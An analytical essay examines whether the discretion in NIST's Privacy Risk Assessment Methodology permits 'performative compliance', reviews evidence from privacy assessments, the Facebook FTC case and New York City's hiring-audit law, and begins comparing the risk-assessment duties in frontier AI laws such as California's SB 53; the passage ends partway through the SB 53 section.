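# Performative compliance in frontier AI risk assessments: lessons from NIST's Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology

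## Risk assessment as regulation, and how NIST's privacy method works

Many governments regulate risky activities by requiring the organizations behind them to assess the risks themselves and document the results. Privacy law has relied on these self-assessments for decades. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now extend the approach to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These developers must assess catastrophic risks, a class of very large harms that each law defines differently, and they largely choose their own methods.

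Balsa (2023), in *Technocracy, pseudoscience & performative compliance*, argues that privacy risk assessments leave so many choices to the assessor that a firm can produce a compliant document without changing what it does. Balsa bases this conclusion on a close examination of one method, the Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology (PRAM) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper does not discuss frontier AI, and determining whether AI developers' assessments have the same weakness requires some detail about how these assessments work and who makes which choice.

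### Impact assessments and risk assessments

An impact assessment is a document in which an organization sets out, usually in advance, the harms a project may cause and what it will do about them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs wrote one for a research system that holds veterans' genetic information. *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) quotes some of the risks the department listed. Someone might re-identify participants despite a promise of anonymity, or participants might misunderstand how much they had agreed to share. The list also includes embarrassment, discrimination by employers or insurers, and access by law enforcement for reasons unrelated to research. The quoted entries don't rate how probable or serious each harm is.

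A privacy risk assessment adds the ratings. Balsa adopts the convention that privacy risk is the product of a harm's likelihood and its impact, and that a document that lists harms without estimating both is only an impact assessment. CSIAC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2021), a report from a US Defense Department information center, breaks the estimate into steps. The assessor considers what could happen to the personal information and how strong and frequent such threats are, then weighs the threats against the system's vulnerabilities and existing controls to estimate a likelihood. The assessor then combines that likelihood with the harm to the people concerned to get a level of risk.

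Writers on privacy often use the two terms interchangeably. European law has its own term, the data protection impact assessment, which covers people's rights and freedoms in general as well as their privacy, and Balsa treats it as falling under the same analysis. Distinguishing the two terms is still useful because a risk assessment gets much of its authority from its ratings. Cronk and Shapiro (2021), in *Quantitative Privacy Risk Analysis*, observe that numbers are easy to summarize and communicate, and carry an authority familiar from fields such as insurance. But insurers calculate from long records of claims, and no comparable records exist for privacy.

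### Why regulators leave the work to firms

Under traditional "command-and-control" regulation, an authority writes detailed rules and punishes those who break them. In collaborative governance, or meta-regulation, firms design and run their own controls under the supervision of a public authority. Privacy scholars have also called this "monitored self-regulation."

Balsa reports several arguments for this division of labor. A firm understands its own systems and operating environment better than an outside official can. Making the firm do the analysis also makes it responsible for the outcome. If the firm assesses a product before launch, it can still change the design at modest cost. The regulator keeps a lighter role, supervising and sometimes auditing.

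Privacy impact assessments became popular from the mid-1990s. Balsa summarizes a history of them by Roger Clarke, who offered two possible explanations. One is that the public was disappointed with the weak privacy laws of the time and pressed for something better. The other is that large organizations were already managing other risks systematically, and privacy was a natural addition. Clarke also saw the assessments as part of a wider trend in industrial societies of making a project's promoters show that it is harmless.

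The scholars who developed the theory attached conditions to it. The organization should consult the people with a stake in the project, follow a systematic procedure and publish the assessment, and the regulator should audit it. The scholars warned that without these conditions, organizations could revert to self-regulation.

Three legal regimes show how far privacy law has adopted the approach:

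- In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 makes federal agencies carry out a privacy impact assessment before they build or buy a computer system that handles identifiable information about the public. The duty falls on government agencies, not on private companies.
- In the European Union, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to assess in advance any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. If a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, the organization must consult the data protection authority before it starts.
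- In California, regulations that took effect in January 2026 require businesses to assess processing that presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy and to weigh that risk against the benefits. The triggers include selling personal information and sharing it for targeted advertising. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way.

None of these regimes prescribes a single method for estimating risk, so an organization that has to produce an assessment must find a procedure elsewhere, such as PRAM.

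### The four worksheets

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops standards and measurement methods but does not regulate companies. Its Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology (PRAM) is free to download from NIST's *Resources* page and consists of four worksheets and a catalog of privacy problems. The basic unit of analysis is the data action, which is any operation a system performs on personal information, such as collecting, storing or sharing it. A data action is "problematic" when it could harm individuals.

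To illustrate the procedure, suppose an online news site wants to earn more from advertising and considers letting an advertising network place a tracking cookie in its readers' browsers. The cookie is a small file that lets the network recognize the same browser on every other site that carries the network's code, and so build a profile of what that reader likes to read. Balsa uses this case to discuss the second worksheet, but it is easy to follow through all four.

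**Worksheet 1** covers business objectives and privacy governance. The analyst first records the organization's mission, what the new system must do, and any privacy-preserving goals the organization may want to advertise to customers. The analyst then lists the applicable privacy laws, any privacy commitments in the organization's stated mission, and its tolerance for privacy risk. NIST deliberately does not define privacy at this stage.

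The news site would record that it needs revenue and that the cookie's function is to let the network match advertisements to readers' interests. It would note the GDPR if it has readers in Europe, and California's rules if it is large enough to fall under them. It would also have to state how much privacy risk it accepts. A site that depends on subscriptions and its readers' trust might well accept a different level of risk from one that depends on advertising.

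In **Worksheet 2**, on system design, the analyst maps how information moves through the system and who handles it at each point. NIST's Privacy Framework, a broader guide to managing privacy within an organization, includes the same kind of map, covering the data actions, the owners or operators of each component, and the interactions with individuals and third parties (Lefkovitz, 2020, *NIST Privacy Framework*). PRAM adds contextual factors, such as whether the organizations involved are public, private or subject to special regulation, and what the public expects of them. Finally, the analyst fills in a table with one row for each data action, noting the data involved, the relevant context and any privacy issues.

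For the news site, the map starts when a reader opens an article. The page contacts the advertising network, which sets or reads the cookie and records which article the reader opened and when. The network adds this to its records from other sites, and an advertiser pays to reach that reader. In the contextual notes, the analyst might record that readers chose to visit the newspaper and have probably never heard of the network. Several of these operations run on computers the newspaper does not control, so the analyst has to decide where the map should stop, and that choice can change the result.

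**Worksheet 3**, on prioritizing risk, is the core of the method. The analyst goes through the data actions using a catalog of two lists. The first covers problematic data actions. Open University's *Privacy Risk Assessment* course material reproduces entries such as appropriation, distortion, induced disclosure, insecurity, re-identification, stigmatization and surveillance. The second covers the problems these actions may cause people: loss of dignity, discrimination, economic loss, loss of trust, and loss of self-determination, which includes physical harm as well as loss of autonomy and liberty.

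NIST built the method around such a catalog because, its representatives told Balsa, the organizations they consulted had found terms like "privacy harm" too vague. With the catalog, an analyst can ask whether a particular operation might embarrass someone or cost them money, without having to define privacy first.

For each potential problem, the analyst estimates how likely it is to arise for a typical individual and how large its impact would be. The analyst combines the two estimates into a risk score and uses the scores to decide which data actions need attention first. In the news site's case, the network's record of a person's reading across many sites fits the catalog's entry for surveillance. If the reader is shown advertisements for a medical treatment on other sites and a colleague sees them, that fits the entry for unanticipated revelation. The analyst would then score the problems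 that could result, such as embarrassment and a loss of trust in the newspaper.

In **Worksheet 4**, the analyst selects controls, which are measures to reduce the highest-ranked risks. The newspaper could ask for consent before the cookie loads, or keep it off articles about health. It could sign a contract that restricts what the network does with the data. It could also give up the cookie and sell contextual advertising, which matches each advertisement to the article on the page and needs no record of the reader's past behavior.

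The appendices to *Mobile Device Security*, a guide from NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE), give a longer example. They follow a fictional accounting firm, Great Seneca Accounting, whose employees use their own phones for work. The firm identifies three privacy risks, each of which matches an entry in the catalog. An administrator who wipes a phone after a security alert may delete an employee's family photos (unwarranted restriction). Security software that monitors the phones may leave employees feeling watched (surveillance). Alerts that pass between several security vendors may expose who did what (unanticipated revelation). For the first risk, the guide suggests blocking a suspicious phone from company systems without wiping it, or wiping only the company's data. For the second, it suggests turning off the collection of location data and of the list of personal apps.

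This example shows PRAM at its most useful, since an engineer could act on every suggestion. The same guide's security assessment of the firm rates each of twelve threats for likelihood, impact and overall risk, but the privacy appendix describes its three risks in words and then proposes remedies, without any ratings. By Balsa's definition, the published privacy example is closer to an impact assessment than to a risk assessment.

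### Where PRAM came from

PRAM grew out of a problem in NIST's own grant program. The agency was funding pilot projects for more trustworthy ways to prove identity online, and each project had to show that it respected a set of principles that included privacy. According to NIST's January 2017 post *Making Privacy Concrete (Three Words Not Usually Found Together)*, grant recipients often struggled to explain how their products did so, and even agreeing on which privacy risks mattered most could take several rounds of discussion. The White House budget office added another reason in July 2016, when it revised Circular A-130, its policy on how federal agencies manage information, and put new emphasis on privacy risk.

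Engineers had a well-developed way of analyzing information security, where the aim is to prevent losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For privacy they had only high-level principles, which were hard to translate into a design. Security methods also left out a large part of the problem, because they deal mainly with unauthorized behavior, such as a break-in, and people can suffer privacy harms from a system that works exactly as its owner intended. Brooks and colleagues give the example of smart electricity meters. A meter that records household consumption in fine detail can reveal when a house is occupied and which appliances are running, even if no one hacks it.

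NIST's answer was NISTIR 8062, a report that Brooks and colleagues released in draft in May 2015 and in final form in January 2017. The report defines risk in terms of the likelihood that a data action will create a problem for individuals and the impact if it does. It also gives engineers three objectives for designing systems. *Predictability* means that people can form reliable expectations about what happens to their data. *Manageability* means that an administrator can correct, delete or selectively disclose data. *Disassociability* means that the system can process information without linking it to particular people more than the system needs to operate.

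The draft report included the PRAM worksheets as an appendix, but the final version did not. When a reader asked why, NIST said it had removed them to streamline the document and make clear that it was an introduction and not guidance. The agency promised to publish the worksheets separately and offered to email them to anyone interested in the meantime.

NIST wanted a process that different people could repeat with measurable results, and the post describes the report as a step toward making privacy "more science than art." NIST also reported that its pilot projects had done better than expected. They used the risk model to find new privacy risks, rank them, explain them to senior managers and put controls in place. These results are encouraging, but NIST was reporting on its own grant recipients. The post gives no figures, does not compare the pilots with projects that used another method,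 and does not establish whether the people whose data the pilots handled were better off.

NIST representatives told Balsa about a pilot in which a chief executive denied that the company used a certain type of data. The company's engineers produced the data map and showed that it did, and a better-informed discussion followed. The step of the procedure that corrected the chief executive's false belief was drawing the map, which did not depend on any score.

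### Legal status

PRAM is voluntary. NIST has no power to impose it on companies and presents it as a tool to help them analyze and prioritize risks. The current version dates from February 2019.

The method is indirectly linked to the law through the Privacy Framework, also voluntary, which NIST first published in January 2020. NIST's *ID.RA-P3 Guidelines and Tools* (2020) page lists worksheet 3 and the catalog among the resources for one of the framework's risk assessment items. Some state law recognizes the framework. Tennessee's privacy act, for example, gives a company a defense against enforcement if its written privacy program reasonably conforms to the framework. A company could use PRAM to help build such a program, though the framework also points to other methods.

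NIST (2025) published a draft of a new edition of the framework, version 1.1, in April 2025 and said the final version would follow later that year. In January 2026, NIST (2026) said the final version was "coming soon in 2026." Version 1.1 was still a draft on November 5, 2026, according to *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026), a page from Centraleyes, a company that sells compliance software.

The new edition seems unlikely to change PRAM. The draft reorganizes the framework to match NIST's current cybersecurity guidance and adds a section on AI and privacy risk, but it still refers readers to PRAM's catalog for examples of the problems people may experience. NIST's other planned resources for 2026 include implementation examples and a guide for small businesses, but NIST did not mention revised worksheets. The 2019 version is therefore still the one in use, as it was when Balsa wrote.

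### Balsa's reading of PRAM

Balsa's paper is a working draft dated October 2023, and a version of it was on the program of a privacy conference in Brussels that May. Balsa examines PRAM task by task, through the first three worksheets and the catalog, looking for "sites of discretion," a term borrowed from earlier work by Green. These are points where the assessor may choose among several permitted answers and the choice can change the result, such as the news site's decision about where to end its data map. At each one, Balsa considers what an "adversarial" organization, meaning one whose interests conflict with privacy, could do and whether an auditor could object. The argument is conceptual. It is based on the text of the method, existing literature, and conversations with NIST representatives, not on a sample of completed assessments, so it can establish what PRAM allows but not how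 often companies exploit it. Balsa chose PRAM because of NIST's authority as a standard-setter and maintains that similar lessons apply to other privacy methods. Balsa does not reject risk assessment altogether, and grants that an organization acting in good faith may find it valuable as a brainstorming exercise.

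## What performative compliance is and how often it has been found

Balsa identifies opportunities for evasion in PRAM but doesn't report any firm using them. Finding out whether firms do requires looking at what they did after writing an assessment. Researchers have collected some evidence of this, mostly on privacy assessments and a New York City law about hiring software. Much of it is ambiguous, because a firm that ignored its assessment can produce the same paperwork as a firm that had nothing to fix.

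### Definition

Performative compliance means producing the documents and procedures a rule requires without changing the practice the rule was meant to change. Balsa takes the phrase from *Industry Unbound*, a 2021 book by the law professor Ari Waldman.

Suppose the news site that considered a tracking cookie earlier had signed its contract with the advertising network before the assessment began, and was going to add the cookie whatever the analyst found. The analyst fills in all four worksheets, ends the data map at the site's own servers, scores the risk as low and files the result. Every statement in the document may be true, but the network still tracks readers across the web just as it would have without an assessment.

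Several other situations can end with the same cookie on the same page:

- In a case of fraud, the site writes that it asks readers for consent and knows that it doesn't. Performative compliance needs no false statement, so an auditor who checks the facts may find nothing to object to.
- In a case of honest error, the analyst believes that the network deletes its records after a day, and is wrong. The site would have acted differently if it had known the truth.
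- In a case of open non-compliance, the site installs the cookie and writes no assessment.
- A sincere assessment can also change nothing. The site was prepared to give up the cookie, examined the whole advertising network, and concluded that its existing safeguards were good enough.

Performative compliance is hardest to distinguish from a sincere assessment, because in both cases an outsider sees a complete document and an unchanged product. The difference is whether the firm would have acted differently if the assessment had gone badly, which nobody can observe directly in a single case. A long series of cases is more informative. If a firm has assessed hundreds of products and never altered, delayed or dropped one, it is difficult to believe that the assessments influence its decisions.

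The definition of performative compliance includes cases without bad intent. Balsa is mainly concerned with "adversarial" organizations, but a company can also comply performatively because nobody with authority over the product reads the reports.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a company's privacy team investigates a product thoroughly and recommends changes, but management launches it without making them. The team did its work sincerely, but the legal duty falls on the company, and a company that routinely ignores such reports is complying performatively even if the reports are good.

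A single overruled report is much weaker evidence, because management may have read it, weighed the risk against the benefits and accepted the risk, which PRAM permits. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports an interview with a privacy manager in Brazil whose company has a procedure for this. When a team can't reduce a high risk in time, it refers the matter to senior leaders, who must formally accept the risk. Their approval is a real decision only if they sometimes refuse.

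The team's position in the company also matters. Landis and Kroll (2024), in *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework*, note that privacy work suffers when a company's privacy team is advisory rather than embedded in product development. An advisory team can write an excellent report but have no way to make anyone act on it.

The other hard case is a firm that improves its documents after an audit but not its product. Suppose an auditor tells the news site that its data map is too narrow. The site extends the map to the advertising network and raises the risk score, but keeps the cookie. If the site then treats the matter as closed, this is performative compliance, because the rule was about the handling of readers' data, which has not changed. The better document still has some value, since it gives a regulator written evidence that the site knew about the risk, and a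 later manager may act on it.

If the auditor had found only a clerical fault, such as a missing description of a safeguard that was already working, correcting the document would have been enough. So one has to know what the auditor objected to before judging the site's response.

### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence is a change that one can date. For example, the engineers may have altered the design after the assessment, or the company may have postponed the launch or added a safeguard that is now running in the product. Checking for such changes takes design documents from before and after the assessment, a record of who decided what, and some testing of the product.

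Even these records can be misleading. Engineers who expect a strict review may abandon a bad idea before anyone writes it down, so the assessment process works but leaves no record. A company may also change a product shortly after an assessment for an unrelated reason, such as a lawsuit or a competitor's success.

Readers can tell very little about the quality of an assessment from the document alone. A US privacy engineer told Wairimu and colleagues that it is very hard to know how accurate the answers in an assessment are without testing. Another interviewee said that a good template can make sure people fill in every field, but not that what they write is correct. Of the 26 professionals in the study, 12 had no explicit criteria for deciding whether a finished assessment was good enough.

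### Why firms might comply on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of how paperwork can come to count as compliance. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but left employers a lot of room to decide what compliance involved. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to one another until they became normal. Judges then began to treat the structures as a sign that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity" because regulated organizations end up shaping what the law means.

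Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, most often when the plaintiffs had little clout. The study measures what judges accepted, so it doesn't show how many of the employers' policies had no effect in practice. It does explain why a firm might want a document that doesn't affect its conduct, since the document still protects the firm once a court or regulator accepts it as evidence of compliance.

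Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem on the auditors' side in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't inspect everything a large organization does, so they examine the organization's own system of controls. Organizations respond by making themselves easy to audit, with written procedures and records that show people followed them. The auditor can then confirm that the control system exists and operates as described, but this does not show that the organization does its underlying work well. Power interprets the spread of auditing, especially in Britain, and does not measure how often audits fail.

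Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy. His book *Industry Unbound* draws on interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal company documents. In Waldman's account, many privacy professionals sincerely believe in their work, but their companies steer it into narrow legal questions, forms and training sessions that seldom interfere with data collection. This resembles the case of the diligent team that management ignores, but across an industry.

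*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, had reached a more favorable conclusion. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. US law then gave these officers few detailed rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, but no one could be sure what it would consider unfair. Breach notification laws added the threat of bad publicity. The officers said this uncertainty had strengthened their position. Since no checklist could guarantee safety, they had to ask what customers would expect, and they could persuade senior managers to take the answer seriously. *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), the pair's later comparison of five countries, found that detailed filing requirements could encourage a narrower concern with legal formalities.

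This is a serious objection to the idea that discretion leads to performative compliance. Edelman studied vague legal duties, as did Bamberger and Mulligan, but they describe nearly opposite results, possibly because the firms expected different reactions. The privacy officers feared a regulator that might look beyond their documents, while Edelman's employers increasingly faced judges who did not. If so, vague duties do the most harm where nobody is likely to examine the result.

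Another explanation is that the researchers talked to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leaders of their profession about their own programs. For an earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and others who build products, and found that privacy barely figured in their design work. A strong program at the top of a company may not reach the people who write the code. Neither set of interviews used a random sample of companies, so they can't establish which pattern is more common.

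### Studies of privacy assessments

Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, reviewed the research on how organizations use privacy impact assessments in practice. They searched four databases in November 2023, found 746 records, and included 45 studies in the final review. Thirty of these contained original research, but only four used surveys, and many of the interview and case studies did not properly explain their data collection or analysis. The review does not estimate how many assessments are performative, and research of this kind could not support an estimate.

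The review does contain many descriptions of the behavior. Some practitioners said that organizations complete an assessment as standard practice and then put it "on a shelf." Others described assessments that began only after a project's design and budget were fixed, when changes were expensive. One experienced consultant reported tension over the wording of final reports, in which core issues were masked to make them less useful to critics. Iwaya and colleagues also cite Bamberger and Mulligan, who found substantial privacy programs in some companies but, in a study of the US Department of Homeland Security, linked "ceremonial" assessments to outside mandates. An agency under such a mandate may adopt the procedure to appear legitimate while changing its existing priorities little.

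Published assessments are a weak basis for judging the work behind them. Balsa cites a study by Robin Bayley and Colin Bennett of Canadian assessments, which found statements that the organization had identified risks and planned suitable remedies, without any description of the remedies. Readers can't tell from such a statement whether the analysis was careful. Most companies don't publish their assessments. Of the 21 people who discussed publication outside the organization in interviews by Wairimu and colleagues, only five reported publishing theirs.

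Those interviews are the most recent evidence on everyday practice. They were held with 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries between February and April 2025, almost seven years after the GDPR took effect. Five participants said organizations mostly do the assessment as an afterthought. Three compared the lighter forms of assessment to box-ticking. One consultant said a finished assessment is not circulated inside the organization and ends up forgotten.

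The definition depends most on what happens to the recommended safeguards, and participants' answers about this varied. Eleven discussed checking whether an organization has carried them out. Six follow up, two had little or no visibility, two were not involved in that stage, and one had negotiated the right to send in independent auditors. Elsewhere in the interviews, several participants complained that organizations assign no clear responsibility for the safeguards and that employees put their main jobs first.

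A shortage of time or staff can cause such failures as easily as indifference can, and the study does not separate these causes. Only four of the 26 participants cited assessments being a formality or documentation exercise as a challenge, while 13 described difficulties with assessing or reducing risks. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts and through referrals, so these counts can't be generalized to other organizations.

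There was also evidence that some assessments influence decisions. A privacy adviser in Britain said the team would stop a project that turned out to be high-risk as a whole, and a head of privacy in Poland blocks activities whose risks are too high. Fifteen participants saw benefits both for the organization and for the people whose data it handles. Wairimu and colleagues conclude that the choice of template or tool matters less than whether the assessment is part of how the organization makes decisions.

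### Facebook's outside assessments and Meta's internal reviews

In one well-documented case, outside assessors approved a privacy program at Facebook that was failing. In 2012 the company accepted an FTC order to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order required a comprehensive privacy program and an independent assessment of it every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers did the assessments, and it concluded in its report for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

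In December 2015, in the middle of that period, *The Guardian* reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users through a personality quiz. The quiz had collected information about the people who took it and their friends, who had not taken it. Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but did not notify users until 2018, when it estimated that up to 87 million were affected.

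The FTC alleged in 2019 that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The new settlement requires assessors to gather their own facts, take samples and run tests, and bars them from relying primarily on what Facebook's management tells them. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, had criticized the older FTC assessments in 2018 for allowing that reliance. Power described the same weakness, in which an assessor can review a company's account of its controls and still learn little about what happens to the data.

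The case only partly fits the definition of performative compliance. Facebook had the required program and assessments, and some of the sharing the order was meant to control continued. But the FTC also accused the company of deceiving users and violating the order, which goes beyond empty paperwork. Facebook had also changed some of its practices. In 2014 it announced that it would stop most apps from collecting data about users' friends, although the FTC alleged that some developers kept their access for years afterward.

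In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that the same company, now called Meta, planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and other risks. Until then, human reviewers had examined most new features before release. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system, along with any requirements it had to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated issues.

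This shows a change in procedure but does not establish performative compliance. An automated review could impose requirements more consistently than a tired human reviewer. It could also approve products because their teams have learned which questionnaire answers get approved. Distinguishing these outcomes would require comparing how often reviews altered or stopped a product before and after the change, and the NPR report did not include that comparison.

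### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires documents that outsiders can count, which is rare in this field. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

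The audits compare how often different groups succeed. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the lower by the higher gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result, keep using the tool and still comply, although it may be sued under other laws.

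Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers had responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

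These low numbers do not prove the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Some employers may use no such tool, and others may have put their audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

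The missing audits are not evidence of performative compliance either, because performative compliance requires a document. An employer that describes its hiring process in a way that escapes the law avoids the paperwork altogether. In a companion study, several auditors said that some clients had also chosen not to post an audit, even though they had paid for one and the law covered the tool. If the auditors were right, those clients broke the publication rule, perhaps because a poor result could help someone sue them.

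Selective publication would also help explain why the published results look so good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing industry said many, possibly most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. The researchers could not determine whether employers were hiding bad results, measuring poorly, or using unusually good tools.

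Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Many of the audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. The researchers calculated that tools that appeared to satisfy the four-fifths rule could often be violating it, depending on who those applicants were. An audit with such gaps can meet the publication requirement, but job seekers can learn very little from it about whether the tool is fair. The gaps may be nobody's fault, though, and the audits don't show whether employers later changed their tools.

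A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller examined how the responsible city agency had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential instances. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff also placed test calls to the city's information line, and 75 percent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency.

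The 17 problems show that a regulator can look at a deficient document and miss the deficiency, even when the law asks for specific statistics that a reader can check. The problems were potential violations, and DLA Piper does not report how serious they were. They also do not show that employers had left biased tools in place. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

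### Assessments that changed practice

The Dutch government's assessments of Microsoft's software are among the clearest examples of assessments changing a product. In 2018 the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security commissioned a consultancy called Privacy Company to assess Microsoft Office, which the government used on about 300,000 workstations. The consultants studied the data Office sent to Microsoft about how people used it, and found that Microsoft could collect up to 25,000 types of events. Microsoft explained little of this to users, who had no adequate way to see or limit the collection. The ministry published the assessment in November 2018 and negotiated with Microsoft over the risks.

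Microsoft agreed to new contract terms, added settings that let customers reduce the data Office sent, and released a tool for viewing that data. The consultants then retested the software and reported in July 2019 that Microsoft had dealt with the high risks in the desktop version, but that problems remained in the online version and some mobile apps. Later that year Microsoft extended the main new terms to its commercial customers worldwide and acknowledged that it had worked them out with the Dutch ministry.

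The order of events strongly suggests that the assessment contributed to the changes, but Microsoft was also under pressure from the European Union's data protection supervisor, who had opened an investigation of the company's contracts with EU institutions in April 2019.

The assessor's position was very different from that of the news site in the PRAM example. The Dutch government was a customer, so it had no product to defend. Under the GDPR it was also responsible for its employees' data and could get into trouble for continuing to use the software. The consultants tested what the software sent, so they did not have to rely on Microsoft's description. Microsoft stood to lose a large contract, and publication added to the pressure. According to Iwaya and colleagues, Sjoera Nas, who worked on the assessment, argued that public reports can give the press, political parties and citizens a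 basis for debating privacy risks.

Few organizations have that much bargaining power, but they can sometimes pool it. A senior privacy adviser in the Netherlands told Wairimu and colleagues about "umbrella" assessments, which examine a cloud provider's service for many organizations at once and give them a basis for negotiation. The adviser had used this kind of leverage to obtain audit rights, which allowed independent auditors to check whether the provider was deleting data on schedule and whether anyone had gained improper access to it.

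A rule can also change practice even if it produces a poor assessment or none. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. A count of published audits would not show that change.

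## What frontier AI laws require developers to assess

Frontier AI laws are too recent to have produced evidence like that from New York City's bias audits. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. But the laws specify which assessments a developer must do, who can read them and which failures can lead to a fine, so their texts show where a developer could comply only on paper.

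### Disclosure, self-imposed rules and outside standards

A law on risk assessment can place three different duties on a developer:

- Under a duty to disclose, the developer must publish its assessment or send it to an authority, whatever the assessment concludes.
- Under a duty to follow its own framework, the developer must keep the promises in its safety framework, the published rules by which it assesses severe risks and chooses safeguards.
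- Under a duty to meet an outside standard, the developer must take a degree of care, or keep risk below a level, that someone else has set.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon unless its filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing. In tests of a new model, the filters stop 90 percent. If the law only requires disclosure, the developer can report the result and release the model. If the law requires the developer to follow its own framework, the release is a violation. But the developer chose the 99 percent threshold and can lower it to 85, which would make the same release lawful. Only an outside standard would let a regulator or a court decide that 90 percent is too low regardless of what the developer promised.

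All three US state laws require developers to make disclosures and follow their own frameworks. The EU's AI Act also holds developers to an outside standard, although a loosely worded one.

The duty to follow one's own framework rules out one form of performative compliance, because a developer that writes a careful framework and then ignores it is breaking the law. But a developer can still comply by writing a framework so loose that it never has to change anything. The duty may even encourage loose frameworks, since a state attorney general can check a numerical promise, such as 99 percent, much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. But customers, employees and critics can also read the framework, and a developer that has already published specific thresholds would have to explain publicly why it was removing them.

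| Law | Who chooses the method? | Who sees the full assessment? | Does a bad result block release? | What can lead to a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | The developer | The developer; the public and the state get summaries | Only if the developer's own framework rules out release | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework |
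| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | As in California, but a state office can add reporting rules | As in California | As in California, plus operating without a filed disclosure statement |
| Illinois's law (from January 2027; framework from January 2028) | The developer | The developer and its auditor; the public and the state get summaries | As in California | As in New York, plus having no audit |
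| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | The developer, subject to review by the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office gets a detailed report and can demand more | Under the Code, yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can also restrict a model | Inadequate assessment or mitigation, withholding information, disobeying the Commission |

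### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

The statute, available in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

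Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller company with an equally large model must publish basic facts about it (such as its intended uses), report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a framework or risk summaries. The clause on civil penalties names only large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller company that breaks the rules that apply to it.

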